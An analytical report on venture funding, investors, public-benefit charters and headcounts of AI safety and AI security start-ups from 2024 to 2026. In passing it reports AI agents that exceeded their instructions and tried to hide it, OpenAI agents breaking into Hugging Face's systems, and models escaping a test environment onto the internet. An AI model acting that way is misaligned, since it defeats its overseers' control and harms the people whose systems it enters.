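# Venture-funded AI safety companies and the growth of the safety field, 2024–2026

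## What a venture-funded safety company is, and the claim about field growth

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. For most of its history, donations and the research budgets of a few large AI developers funded the field. From 2024 on, a growing number of start-ups raised venture capital (money given to a young company for a share of its ownership) to sell safety products, such as tools that show what goes on inside a model, tests of what it can do, and monitors for software that acts on its own. By one estimate, the field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Whether paying customers now drive that growth depends a good deal on which firms one counts.

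### Who paid before 2024

In 2023, the money for AI safety work came mostly from donors. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally of grant databases updated in January 2025, estimates that Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, spent about $46 million on AI safety that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and small groups, added perhaps $4 million. A nonprofit would apply, receive a fixed sum, spend it and apply again. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, began with such a grant. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) recorded $1,535,480 for its startup costs in June 2023.

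University researchers supplied labour but little separate funding. Most academic safety groups relied on grants from the same donors, and the overview's best guess is that universities independently added about $1 million a year. A US National Science Foundation programme provided another $10 million in 2023, but Open Philanthropy paid for part of that too.

The remaining group worked inside AI companies, which paid them out of investors' money and revenue. The overview estimates the cost by multiplying a guessed team size by a typical salary, then doubling it for taxes, offices and computing. For DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm, Conjecture, this comes to about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). So donors outspent the companies by roughly two and a half to one, though the company figure probably understates computing costs. Conjecture was founded in 2022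 and had raised $25 million in venture capital, so funding safety research this way is older than the boom.

### What venture investors buy

A venture investor buys newly issued shares in a company, whereas a donor who makes a grant gets no ownership. Each sale of new shares is called a funding round. The first is usually a seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. The company's valuation is the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares.

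Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million Series B at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of how the inner workings of a neural network produce its behaviour. If the valuation includes the new money, as is usual, the investors got 12 percent of the company (150 divided by 1,250). The valuation applies the price a few investors paid for their shares to the whole company, and it can turn out to mean very little. MPower Financing, a lender to international students, sold shares at $15.50 in a 2021 round. In early 2025, short of cash, it agreed to let two lenders turn their debt into shares at $2.25, about 85 percent less (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, 2026).

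Every round also shrinks the existing owners' share. A founder who owns 60 percent of a company before it sells a 12 percent stake owns just under 53 percent afterward, and a few more rounds can end the founder's majority. Apart, a research group that encouraged safety start-ups, gave this as a reason to take investment late. Its post *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* warned readers to "always remember that investors invest for profit."

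Investors usually profit when a larger company buys the firm, or when it lists on a stock exchange and they can sell their shares. Dividends are rare because a young company spends whatever it earns. Most start-ups never reach either outcome, so the few that do have to cover the losses on the others. If a fund puts equal sums into ten companies and nine return nothing, the tenth must return ten times its stake for the fund to break even. For someone who bought Goodfire shares at a $1.25 billion valuation, a tenfold return would require the company to be worth $12.5 billion, or more if it issues new shares that dilute the stake.

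Alice, a firm that tests AI models for harmful output, offers a rough guide to how much such a company would have to sell. It raised money in August 2026 at a valuation of $800 million, with annual recurring revenue close to $100 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m*. At the same ratio of eight to one, a $12.5 billion valuation implies sales of about $1.6 billion a year. The big safety donors together spent about $80 million in 2023, so a venture-funded safety company can't satisfy its investors by serving the old field and needs many customers from the wider economy.

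### What a public benefit charter binds directors to do

Many of these firms are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charter names a public purpose. Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the greatest long-term value for stockholders and may weigh other people's interests only as a means to that end. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, PBC directors must instead balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter.

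The difference shows most when someone wants to buy the company. A rescue of MPower, a PBC, would have let two lenders raise their stake from about 25 percent to about 85 percent. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal. At an ordinary company, a Delaware rule known as Revlon would have required the directors to seek the best price reasonably available. On July 29, 2026, a Delaware judge held that this rule does not govern PBC directors and dismissed the suit. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the ruling as the first written decision on the point. By the same reasoning, the board of a safety company could accept a lower bid from a buyer who promised to continue the research.

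The board could also take the higher bid. The statute gives the public no claim on the directors. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company they need at least 2 percent of the shares. A director meets the duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard protects a board that keeps choosing revenue about as well as one that keeps choosing safety. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require publication. Since 2020 the statute has not required a supermajority vote to drop PBC status. Gibson Dunn also cautions against reading too much into the MPower ruling, which rejected a thin complaint, left open whether courts should apply some softer form of scrutiny, and may be appealed.

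Founders who want firmer protection have to add it themselves. At Luthien (2026), a small company that builds controls for AI agents, the two founders hold shares that carry seven times the normal votes. Apollo Research (2026), which became a PBC in January 2026, reserves two seats on its planned larger board for directors who are independent of its funders and may put the mission first.

### Which firms count

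In this report, a *safety company* is a for-profit firm, other than a developer of frontier models, that sells tools or services for understanding, testing or monitoring AI and states that it aims to reduce severe AI risks. An *AI security company* protects deployed AI products from attack, misuse or costly error without making severe risk its stated purpose. Zenity, which raised $125 million to police AI agents (Gordon, 2026, *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round*), is an AI security company. When fear of rogue AI filled the news in September 2026, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) found in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that the start-up founders they spoke with were thinking about cybersecurity.

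Other firms, such as Goodfire, are harder to classify. Its first funding announcement, *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), stated that the company aimed "to mitigate catastrophic risks", while its product was a set of debugging tools for developers. It has since partnered with the Mayo Clinic, and it has used interpretability to find possible markers of Alzheimer's disease inside a biological model. Goodfire is a safety company by its stated aim, but an employee who looks for disease markers is not obviously doing AI safety. Its headcount is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the number of safety jobs there.

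Alice is an AI security company rather than a safety company, though it's a close call. It began in 2018 as ActiveFence, a trust and safety vendor that tracked fraud rings and extremist networks on consumer platforms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026). It now tests AI models with malicious prompts before release and sells filters for models in use. Alice (2026) says eight of the ten leading AI labs are customers, and its funding announcement cites reports of AI agents that exceeded their instructions and tried to hide it. But it calls itself a "trust, safety, and security company", and its stated business is stopping abuse, data leaks and unintended behaviour. Alice has more than 150 researchers, so counting it as a safety company would add about a quarter to the 2025 estimate of about 600 people in technical AI safety.

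Asymptote Labs, a New York start-up, sells to corporate security teams. Its free tool, Beacon, records the prompts, commands and file edits of coding agents, and its paid platform can block risky actions such as data leaks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Asymptote Labs raises $5.5M to track and control what AI agents do*). Apollo Research sells a similar tool, Watcher, which catches dangerous behaviour by coding agents. Apollo differs in saying that it exists to reduce extreme risks, which makes it a safety company, while Asymptote is an AI security company.

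Sorting firms by mission statement is uncomfortable, since any firm can write one, but sorting them by product would be worse. Apart's post contrasted $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for safety. A commenter asked whether the larger figure already included plenty of work on reliability, monitoring, interpretability and security, and the reply was "You are completely right." If AI safety includes everyone who makes AI behave as its owner wishes, the field was never small and there isn't much growth to explain.

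The definition excludes frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because their customers buy AI rather than safety, though some of these developers would meet most of its criteria. Anthropic is a PBC whose founding charter, quoted in Willison (2026), commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's improvement, and it had raised over $7 billion in venture capital by the time of the funding overview. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and finished converting its business into a PBC in late 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) reported. The overview put Anthropic's staff at 164, with 10 to 40 of them in safety, and OpenAI's at 1,268, with 5 to 20. Including such firms would count every chatbot subscription as demand for safety. Their safety researchers still count toward the field's total. Frontier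 developers also buy from safety companies and sometimes own part of them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A, according to *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*.

### The claim and what it predicts

The claim is that between 2024 and 2026, customers' willingness to pay for safety work did more to increase the number of safety jobs than philanthropy or public alarm did. Customers are said to have become more willing to pay mainly because businesses began to deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The supposed mechanism is that an agent that can edit files and send messages can do expensive damage, so its owner buys tests and monitors, and the firms that sell them hire more people.

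Several founders have made parts of this argument. In a forum post from late 2023, Eric Ho, who went on to lead Goodfire, guessed that risk and compliance would account for a mid to high single-digit percentage of all spending on AI, and expected agents to bring "plenty of safety problems" once they worked. Apollo attributed its change of form to a "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations. Luthien cited the accelerating adoption of coding agents and the slowness of grants. These founders have something to sell, and their statements are better evidence of what they believed than of what happened.

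If the claim is true, safety companies should hold a large share of the new jobs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the source of the headcounts above, measures them in full-time equivalents (one person's full working time). Of the roughly 700 added between 2022 and 2025, about 300 were technical and 400 were in policy, governance and advocacy, where safety companies have little to sell. A few dozen jobs at companies would be far too few to support the claim, however quickly those companies had grown. Jobs at a nonprofit would support it if customers' fees paid for them.

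The money should also come from customers, or from investors who expect a return because they expect customers. Money from mission-driven investors, who pick companies partly for their effect on AI safety, is weaker evidence, since some of it might otherwise have gone out as grants. A company's need for the work is not enough either if a donor funds the team that does it. For example, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

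Growth should follow the adoption of agents, but only loosely, because investors fund what they think is coming and a company may hire well before it has much to sell. In his 2023 post, Ho called his agent ideas "a bit early", given the lack of economically valuable agents, and Conjecture had its $25 million by about then. Even allowing for early investment, hiring that was already under way at that point needs some other explanation.

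Finally, the jobs should be ones that would not have existed otherwise. The 2025 count lists 19 full-time equivalents at Apollo, which was still a nonprofit at the time. When Apollo became a company, those jobs moved from the nonprofit to the for-profit category, but the field did not grow. Nor does it grow when a researcher leaves a developer's safety team for a start-up, unless the developer replaces them. The field could gain indirectly if donors who no longer have to support Apollo fund others instead, but Apollo expects philanthropy to keep paying for part of its governance and research work. A safety company's headcount therefore doesn't show how many of its employees would have been doing the same research on a grant.

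## Funding records: who raised money and from whom

Funding rounds are the easiest part of the claim to check because companies tend to announce them. An announcement usually gives the amount and the lead investor, who negotiates the price and often invests the most. The table lists rounds that safety and AI security companies announced between August 2024 and November 2026, plus one from a company that fits neither category.

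| Date | Company | Round | Lead investor | What it sells | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Goodfire | Seed, $7M | Lightspeed | Interpretability tools | Safety |
| Apr 2025 | Goodfire | Series A, $50M | Menlo Ventures | Interpretability tools | Safety |
| Jul 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Seed, $15M | NFDG | Insurance for AI agents | AI security |
| Jul 2025 | Promptfoo | Series A, $18.4M | Insight Partners | Security tests for AI applications | AI security |
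| Sep 2025 | Irregular | Seed and Series A, $80M | Sequoia, Redpoint | Stress tests of frontier models | AI security (close call) |
| Jan 2026 | Apollo Research | Seed, amount undisclosed | 50Y | Model evaluations, agent monitoring | Safety |
| Feb 2026 | Goodfire | Series B, $150M | B Capital | Interpretability tools | Safety |
| Apr 2026 | General Analysis | Seed, $10M | Altos Ventures | Security for AI agents | AI security |
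| May 2026 | Gray Swan | Series A, $40M | Wing, Madrona | Attack tests and real-time blocking | AI security (close call) |
| Aug 2026 | Alice | $140M | Apax Digital | Attack tests and filters | AI security |
| Nov 2026 | Dante Security | Seed, $10M | NFX | Tracing of workplace agents | AI security |
| Nov 2026 | Sequent | Pre-seed, $2.2M | Frachtis, Metaplanet | Mathematical proofs about software | Neither |

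Irregular (2025) announced its $80 million as a single sum, but CTech reported that Sequoia put $30 million into a first round and that a second round of about $50 million followed a few weeks later. The company's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2025), described the total as combined seed and Series A funding. Brandom (2025) reported in *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* that a source close to the deal put the valuation at $450 million. By September 2026 the company was raising money again, at a $1.5 billion valuation, with Thrive Capital and Greenoaks leading, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). The table omits this round because the parties had not yet finalised it.

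### How much the total depends on the label

Goodfire raised $207 million over three rounds, nearly three-quarters of it in its Series B. No other company in the table that meets the strict definition of a safety company disclosed an amount. Apollo Research said only that its round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than it wanted to take.

The AI security companies in the table raised another $313 million for a range of products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, profiled at its launch in Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025), insures businesses against harm done by their AI agents. Promptfoo simulates attacks on AI applications to find their weak points (SiliconANGLE, *Promptfoo raises $18.4M to build AI security and evaluation platform*, 2025). Dante Security's software finds the agents running inside a company and assigns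 each a named human owner (Dina, *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*, 2026). General Analysis sells security infrastructure to businesses that are deploying AI agents.

Among other AI security firms, HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026, part of which it will spend on securing coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). White Circle, whose software blocks forbidden or destructive actions by AI applications, raised $11 million in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *White Circle raises 11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*). Vero Security raised the same amount in November to monitor the AI tools that employees use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work*). Zenity raised $125 million and Asymptote Labs raised $5.5 million, both in 2026, bringing the total for AI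 security to about $566 million. The two categories together total $773 million.

Two of the AI security companies, Gray Swan and Irregular, could reasonably be counted as safety companies instead. Gray Swan grew out of AI safety research at Carnegie Mellon University, and 11 recent system cards (documents that developers publish about new models) cite its work. But its announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), covers leaked data and hijacked agents, and its stated mission of helping the world "use AI safely and securely" could fit almost any security vendor. Irregular is harder to classify. It calls itself a security lab, but its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that it works with governments "to ensure human control over AI models when they behave unpredictably", which is close to a statement about severe risk. Counting both as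 safety companies would raise the safety total from $207 million to $327 million.

The total would be much higher still if it included companies that use AI to protect ordinary software. Two such companies announced large rounds on December 3, 2026. Method Security, which tests a customer's defences the way an attacker would, raised $140 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation*). The Belgian firm Aikido raised $370 million at a valuation of $4 billion, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *Belgium’s Aikido Security raises $370M at $4B valuation for AI cyber defence*). Neither company's business is making AI itself safer. Including them would bring the total to almost $1.3 billion, about six times the strict total.

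Published market totals have the same weakness. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, a page that promotes a paid market report, counted nine deals worth about $439 million through May 2026, more than four times the $96 million from four deals through May 2025. Two $150 million rounds, Goodfire's Series B and an investment in LMArena, make up most of the 2026 total. LMArena is best known for ranking chatbots by users' votes, and few safety researchers would recognise it as part of their field. Without those two rounds, the 2026 total is still about 45% higher than the year before, at $139 million. A fairer comparison would also remove the largest 2025 deals, which would make the growth look stronger.

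### Who invested, from seed to later rounds

Investors are at least as hard to classify as companies, because the main evidence is how they describe themselves. *AI safety and entrepreneurship*, a guide for founders on the forum LessWrong, collects some of these descriptions. Juniper Ventures backs companies "working to make AI safe, secure and beneficial for humanity", so it is clearly mission-driven. Mythos Ventures favours "prosocial technologies for the transformative AI era". Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, looks for "deep tech that benefits humanity in the long run", which could include much besides AI safety. These last two also seem mission-driven, though this is less certain.

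Goodfire is the only company in the table with several rounds. Deng's announcement of the seed round lists seven funds, two of which (Juniper and Mythos) are mission-driven. Goodfire's Series A announcement lists seven investors, but not Juniper or Mythos. Juniper returned for the Series B, whose nine named investors also include Salesforce's venture arm and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. General investors led all three rounds.

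These figures count investors, and Goodfire has not published how much each one invested. Still, the seed round was so small that the early mission-driven money can only be a small share of the total. Even if Juniper and Mythos had supplied half of the round, their $3.5 million would be less than 2 percent of what Goodfire has raised. Their money may have mattered more at the time than its size suggests, because a company with no product needs someone to invest first. But Lightspeed, a large general fund, was leading from the start, so Goodfire probably would have raised money without the mission-driven funds.

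Anthropic, which invested in Goodfire's Series A, is hard to classify. It is a frontier developer with a practical use for interpretability, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the investment by calling the research "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. His explanation suggests that Anthropic chose Goodfire partly for its effect on safety. If Anthropic is counted as mission-driven, each of the later rounds had one such investor, which is still a smaller share than at the seed stage.

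50Y led Apollo's seed round, and the other investors included Juniper, the Safe AI Fund (SAIF) and Macroscopic Ventures. Two of the named funds have AI safety as their stated purpose, which makes the round weaker evidence of commercial demand than Goodfire's. Apollo also says that it works with investors "who understand and support our mission", but any company would say something similar, and the statement doesn't establish how 50Y chooses its investments.

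Mission-driven funds also invest outside AI safety. Metaplanet co-led the round for Sequent, a London start-up that uses AI to prove that software obeys its rules. An engineer writes a rule in plain language, for example that no user can withdraw more than their balance. The AI searches for a proof, and a separate checker that uses no AI accepts or rejects every step. The first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost money in 2023 to a flaw that Sequent's chief executive had accidentally introduced into a programming tool, according to Dina (2026), in *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*. The technical co-founder, Ramana Kumar, used to do safety research at Google DeepMind. Proofs of this kind might one day help to check code written by AI, but Sequent currently sells assurance about financial software, so it falls outside both categories.

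Tallinn is a clear example of an investor who might otherwise have given the money as grants. He supports both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Metaplanet, and he led Anthropic's first large round in 2021. If he moves money from grants to shares, it may only be because his preferred way of giving has changed.

General investors seem to treat safety and AI security as parts of one market. Wing invested in both Goodfire and Gray Swan. Menlo led Goodfire's Series A and took part in General Analysis's seed round, and NFX backed both Alice and Dante. Some of the newer shareholders have a business interest of their own. Snowflake, a data company, invested in Gray Swan and has built Gray Swan's protection into its own AI products. SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, invested in Alice, which sells to the same kind of customer.

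The stated reasons for these investments support the claim about agents for some companies more than for others. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* explains the Gray Swan investment almost entirely by businesses' need to secure agents, which will otherwise "mostly be relegated to small projects and sandboxes". Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav similarly predicted in 2025 that interaction between AI systems would break existing security. Goodfire's early investors gave different reasons. In 2024 a Lightspeed partner described its tools as a basic building block for AI developers, and in 2025 a Menlo investor spoke of helping businesses understand and control their models. Both expected Goodfire to find customers, which fits the broader claim about commercial demand, but neither mentioned agents, and Goodfire has raised the largest sum any safety company has disclosed.

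### Accelerators and the smallest cheques

Seldon Labs runs an accelerator for AI security and assurance companies. Start-ups may join an accelerator before a seed round to get a few months of advice and introductions, often in return for shares. Seldon Labs is a for-profit business, but it sought funding for its second batch on Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, so donors were helping to prepare companies for venture investors.

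By Seldon Lab's own account, its first batch, which included Andon Labs and Lucid Computing, raised more than $10 million and sold to Anthropic and xAI. That is a good result for a small programme. However, an accelerator has an incentive to advertise its successes, and the companies might have raised money anyway. If all of them counted as safety companies, their funding would add about 5 percent to Goodfire's total.

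The second batch of six teams included Luthien, which had already been through Catalyze Impact's incubator. *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* presented the incubator's graduates, many of which had no obvious product to sell. One protects whistleblowers at AI companies, and another runs fellowships. At this stage charities and start-ups differ little, and a founder may not know which they are building.

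SAIF invests a little later, once a company exists. *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, an AI-generated listing on the Effective Altruism website, describes the fund's standard offer as $100,000 and regular mentoring from Geoff Ralston, a former president of the accelerator Y Combinator. The fund invests through a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, which turns the money into shares when the company next sells some at a fixed price. The agreement has a valuation cap of $10 million, so if investors in the next round value the company at $30 million, SAIF's money still converts as though the company were worth $10 million. That gives SAIF about 1 percent before the new investors' shares dilute it. A company valued below $10 million would give up a larger share.

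A cheque of that size pays one researcher for a few months. Its main use is to keep a team together until it can raise a seed round. At this stage, mission-driven investors probably have the most influence over which companies exist, though they have much less influence over how large those companies become.

### What $150 million buys

If Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation includes the $150 million raised in its Series B, the investors bought 12 percent of a company that was worth $1.1 billion before the round. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) supports that reading, since it reported that the company was "now valued" at $1.25 billion. If that was instead the value before the round, the investors bought 10.7 percent (150 divided by 1,400).

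How much research the money pays for depends on what each researcher costs. If salary, taxes, office space and computing come to $500,000 a year per person, $150 million pays for 300 researcher-years, or 100 people for three years. At $300,000 per person, it would pay for 500 researcher-years. At $1 million, which is possible for someone who runs large experiments on frontier models, it would pay for 150. The $1.5 million grant that started Apollo in 2023 would have paid for about three researcher-years at $500,000 each.

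A hundred people for three years would be a large addition to a field with about 600 technical staff, but that figure is an upper limit. Goodfire also has to pay for platform engineers, customer-facing staff and the computing its customers use, and some of its scientists study biology. If half the money went to safety research, it would support 50 people for three years.

The safety company rounds in the table can explain only a small part of the field's growth up to 2025, mainly because of when they closed. The headcount estimates cover 2022 to 2025. Goodfire had raised $57 million by the end of that period and closed its Series B in February 2026, while Apollo announced its first venture round after 2025. If Goodfire had spent all $57 million by the end of 2025, at $500,000 per person per year, it could have employed 114 people for one year, whereas the field had added about 700 people.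 Other companies also raised money, including Conjecture before 2024. But more than three-quarters of the $773 million raised by safety and AI security companies arrived in 2026, so any large effect on jobs would have to appear in later headcounts.

### Where the records mislead

Funding rounds reflect investors' expectations, and at the seed stage investors may have very little evidence to go on. When Dante raised its $10 million, its first paying customers were only just "coming on board". Irregular was further along in September 2025, with what it called "millions in annual revenue". If that meant less than $10 million, investors valued the company at more than 45 times its annual sales. Alice's investors valued it at about seven to ten times annual sales, depending on whose valuation is right. Alice's valuation therefore reflected existing customers much more than Irregular's, which depended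 mainly on customers it had yet to win.

Valuations can also be uncertain. Alice did not include one in its announcement. Its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company was worth close to $1 billion, while the Israeli newspaper Calcalist put it at $700 million to $800 million (Dina, 2026, *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*). The gap is about twice the size of the round. Alice's lifetime total of $280 million includes money raised for its earlier trust and safety business, so only the 2026 round belongs in a count of recent AI security funding.

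A high valuation doesn't guarantee good safety work either. Between July and September 2026, several leading developers disclosed that their models had escaped from Irregular's test environment onto the internet. Irregular accepted part of the blame, citing a misconfigured internet connection. Investors were nevertheless preparing to value the company at more than three times its valuation a year earlier, and Nevo said that the bad publicity had done no damage. The higher valuation makes sense if investors were judging how much developers would spend on testing, but an outsider can learn little from it about how well Irregular does the testing.

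Some funding rounds are never made public, and others are hard to confirm. Simplify's *Haize Labs*, a profile on a jobs site, mentions a $12.5 million seed round from General Catalyst in August 2024 for Haize Labs, a New York company that tests AI models, but lists its total funding as "N/A". The totals above exclude this round, and including it would change them by less than 2 percent. The lack of data on failed attempts to raise money is a more serious gap. Companies rarely announce these failures, so we can't tell from a list of successful rounds whether investors backed most of the safety companies that approached them or only a handful.

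A few large rounds also distort the totals. Goodfire's Series B and the 2026 rounds of Alice, Zenity and HiddenLayer make up two-thirds of the $773 million, and the other eleven announcements make up the rest. If Goodfire had delayed its Series B by a year, the safety total would have dropped from $207 million to $57 million, even with no loss of jobs or customers.

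## Headcounts: how many safety jobs the companies added

Safety companies account for about a tenth of the new technical jobs in AI safety and less than a twentieth of all the new jobs. These shares come from adding up the staff estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in which Stephen McAleese tried to list every AI safety organisation. The estimate of 1,100 people in the field comes from the same list. He estimated that Goodfire had about 29 staff, though by September 2025 it had raised enough money to employ 114 people for a year at $500,000 each.

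### How McAleese counted

McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, to find organisations, then made an intuitive guess at how many people worked on safety at each one, based on its website and team page, LinkedIn, and published research. At large employers, McAleese counted only teams working full time on safety, so Google DeepMind appears on the technical list with 30 people.

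The technical list has 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active organisations. (The published table shows 66, probably because McAleese deleted a duplicate entry.) Another 25 people worked at three organisations that closed in 2024. The non-technical list, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, has about 500 people at 49 organisations. Adding the two lists gives the 1,100.

The 2022 figure comes from McAleese's earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which estimated 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers and rounded them to 300 and 100. Its ranges were wide, at 99 to 558 for technical researchers and 41 to 203 for non-technical ones. The 2025 technical total is just above the top of the 2022 range, so the field very likely grew, but by how much is very uncertain.

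### Why the growth rates disagree

McAleese reports that technical staff grew by 21 percent a year. But growing from 300 to 600 in three years requires a rate of 26 percent, or 30 percent using the unrounded figures of 277 and 604.

The lower rate comes from an exponential curve that McAleese fitted to every year from 2010 to 2025, including a slow decade before 2020. McAleese had no staff numbers for most past years, so the model assigns each organisation its 2025 headcount from the year it was founded. This inflates the early figures, which lowers the estimated growth rate. The estimate for DeepMind in 2010, when it had only just started, is 30 safety researchers. The estimate for the whole field in 2022 is 386 people, over a hundred more than McAleese had counted at the time.

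The 2022 post assumed instead that each organisation had grown steadily from zero to its current size, and estimated growth at 28 percent a year. It forecast 484 technical staff for 2025, about 20 percent fewer than McAleese later counted.

The gap is larger for non-technical work. Growth from 100 to 500 in three years is 71 percent a year, while McAleese's model, a straight line through the years since 2010, gives about 30 percent. Some of the difference may come from an uncertain starting estimate, since one reader of the 2022 post argued that the number that year was nearer 55. The number of researchers using the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar also suggests fast growth, rising from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

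The 2022 and 2025 counts are the better guide to who created the jobs, because McAleese made each one in its own year. But the 2025 list is more thorough. It includes 13 organisations and individual researchers, with 96 staff in total, that it dates to 2021 or earlier but the 2022 table doesn't name. Some of these people were probably in the 2022 table's catch-all row for independent researchers, students and trainees. McAleese found the others later, so they inflate the growth between the two counts.

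### Which employers grew

The table below sorts both technical lists by type of employer. The smallest groups are hard to classify, because a three-person research team may not say publicly whether it is a charity or a company. Apollo Research and Luthien are listed as nonprofits because neither had yet become a company.

| Employer | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 48 | 254 | +206 |
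| Universities | 68 | 136 | +68 |
| Frontier developers | 55 | 90 | +35 |
| Safety companies | 26 | 58 | +32 |
| Government | 0 | 51 | +51 |
| AI security companies | 0 | 15 | +15 |
| Independent and other | 80 | not counted | −80 |
| Total | 277 | 604 | +327 |

Safety companies added 32 of the 327 technical jobs, or 10 percent. The drop of 80 in the "other" row reflects a change of method more than a loss of people. Leaving that row out raises total growth to 407 and lowers the companies' share to 8 percent. If instead all 96 people at the older organisations were already in the field in 2022 but went uncounted, real growth was 231 and the companies' share was 14 percent.

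Almost all of the companies' growth came from Goodfire. Without its 29 people, employment at safety companies rose only from 26 to 29 between 2022 and 2025. Conjecture stayed at 10 despite its early venture funding. GoodAI, a Czech company, fell from 10 to 5, and Aligned AI from 4 to 2. Encultured AI, which had 2 people in 2022, isn't on the later list. Three small companies, Guide Labs, Tilde and Softmax, added 12 people between them, which roughly made up for the losses.

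Governments added more technical staff than the safety companies did. Nearly all of them, about 50 people, worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023. The non-technical list adds another 25 people at the institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies that sell safety tools are almost absent from that list. Together, the two lists include 136 public-sector jobs, over four times the 32 that the safety companies added. Those 32 are less than 5 percent of the roughly 700 jobs that the whole field gained.

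Including AI security companies raises the share of technical growth from 10 percent to 14 percent. McAleese's list has four such firms (Lakera, Realm Labs, Virtue AI and Gray Swan), with only 15 people between them. It omits Alice, a single firm whose 150 researchers would nearly triple the share, to 41 percent, if they were all counted as new jobs. That count would be far too high, because Alice has employed people to track online abuse since 2018 and the figure of 150 dates from 2026.

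One could also count Apollo's 19 people, on the grounds that demand for its evaluations helped create their jobs even while it was a nonprofit. This raises safety companies' share of technical growth to 16 percent, or 20 percent with the four AI security firms. The latter is about the highest reasonable estimate from McAleese's list.

### What the critics corrected

In a comment on the 2025 post, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had really counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", since many academics do safety research without using the label or joining such an organisation. The researcher added that the list missed many Chinese groups, including some that do use the label. McAleese accepted the first point and agreed that some organisations might be missing.

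The same critic put the Berkeley group's technical staff at about 18, while the list had 10. The 2022 count gave the group 25, so the two lists show a loss of 15 people at one university centre, and about half of that loss is an error. An error of about eight people is large compared with the 32 that all the safety companies together added.

Other corrections suggested instead that some counts were too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, pointed out that the centre's 25 people also work on AI ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the risks of advanced AI. The count of 15 for the Ada Lovelace Institute is probably too high for the same reason. Overall, the technical number is likely too low, while parts of the non-technical number are too high.

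McAleese's estimates for past years have also risen with each revision, as new searches found people who had been working in the field all along. One commenter calculated that, if this pattern holds, the current list misses a third to a half of the field. The technical total would then be between 900 and 1,200.

The biggest dispute is over the number of safety staff at frontier developers. McAleese estimated 85 technical safety staff across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a reader replied that DeepMind's team alone had more than 40. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 safety staff at those three developers and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. That estimate included about 200 at OpenAI, where McAleese had 15.

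The gap is too wide for six months of hiring to explain, so McAleese and Olson were probably counting different things. McAleese looked for teams doing technical safety research or interpretability, while Olson's total may include people who write usage policies or filter harmful content. Mentat complains that the column doesn't define the category. If Olson's figure is right, technical headcount growth since 2022 was about 615 rather than 327, and the safety companies' share falls to 5 percent.

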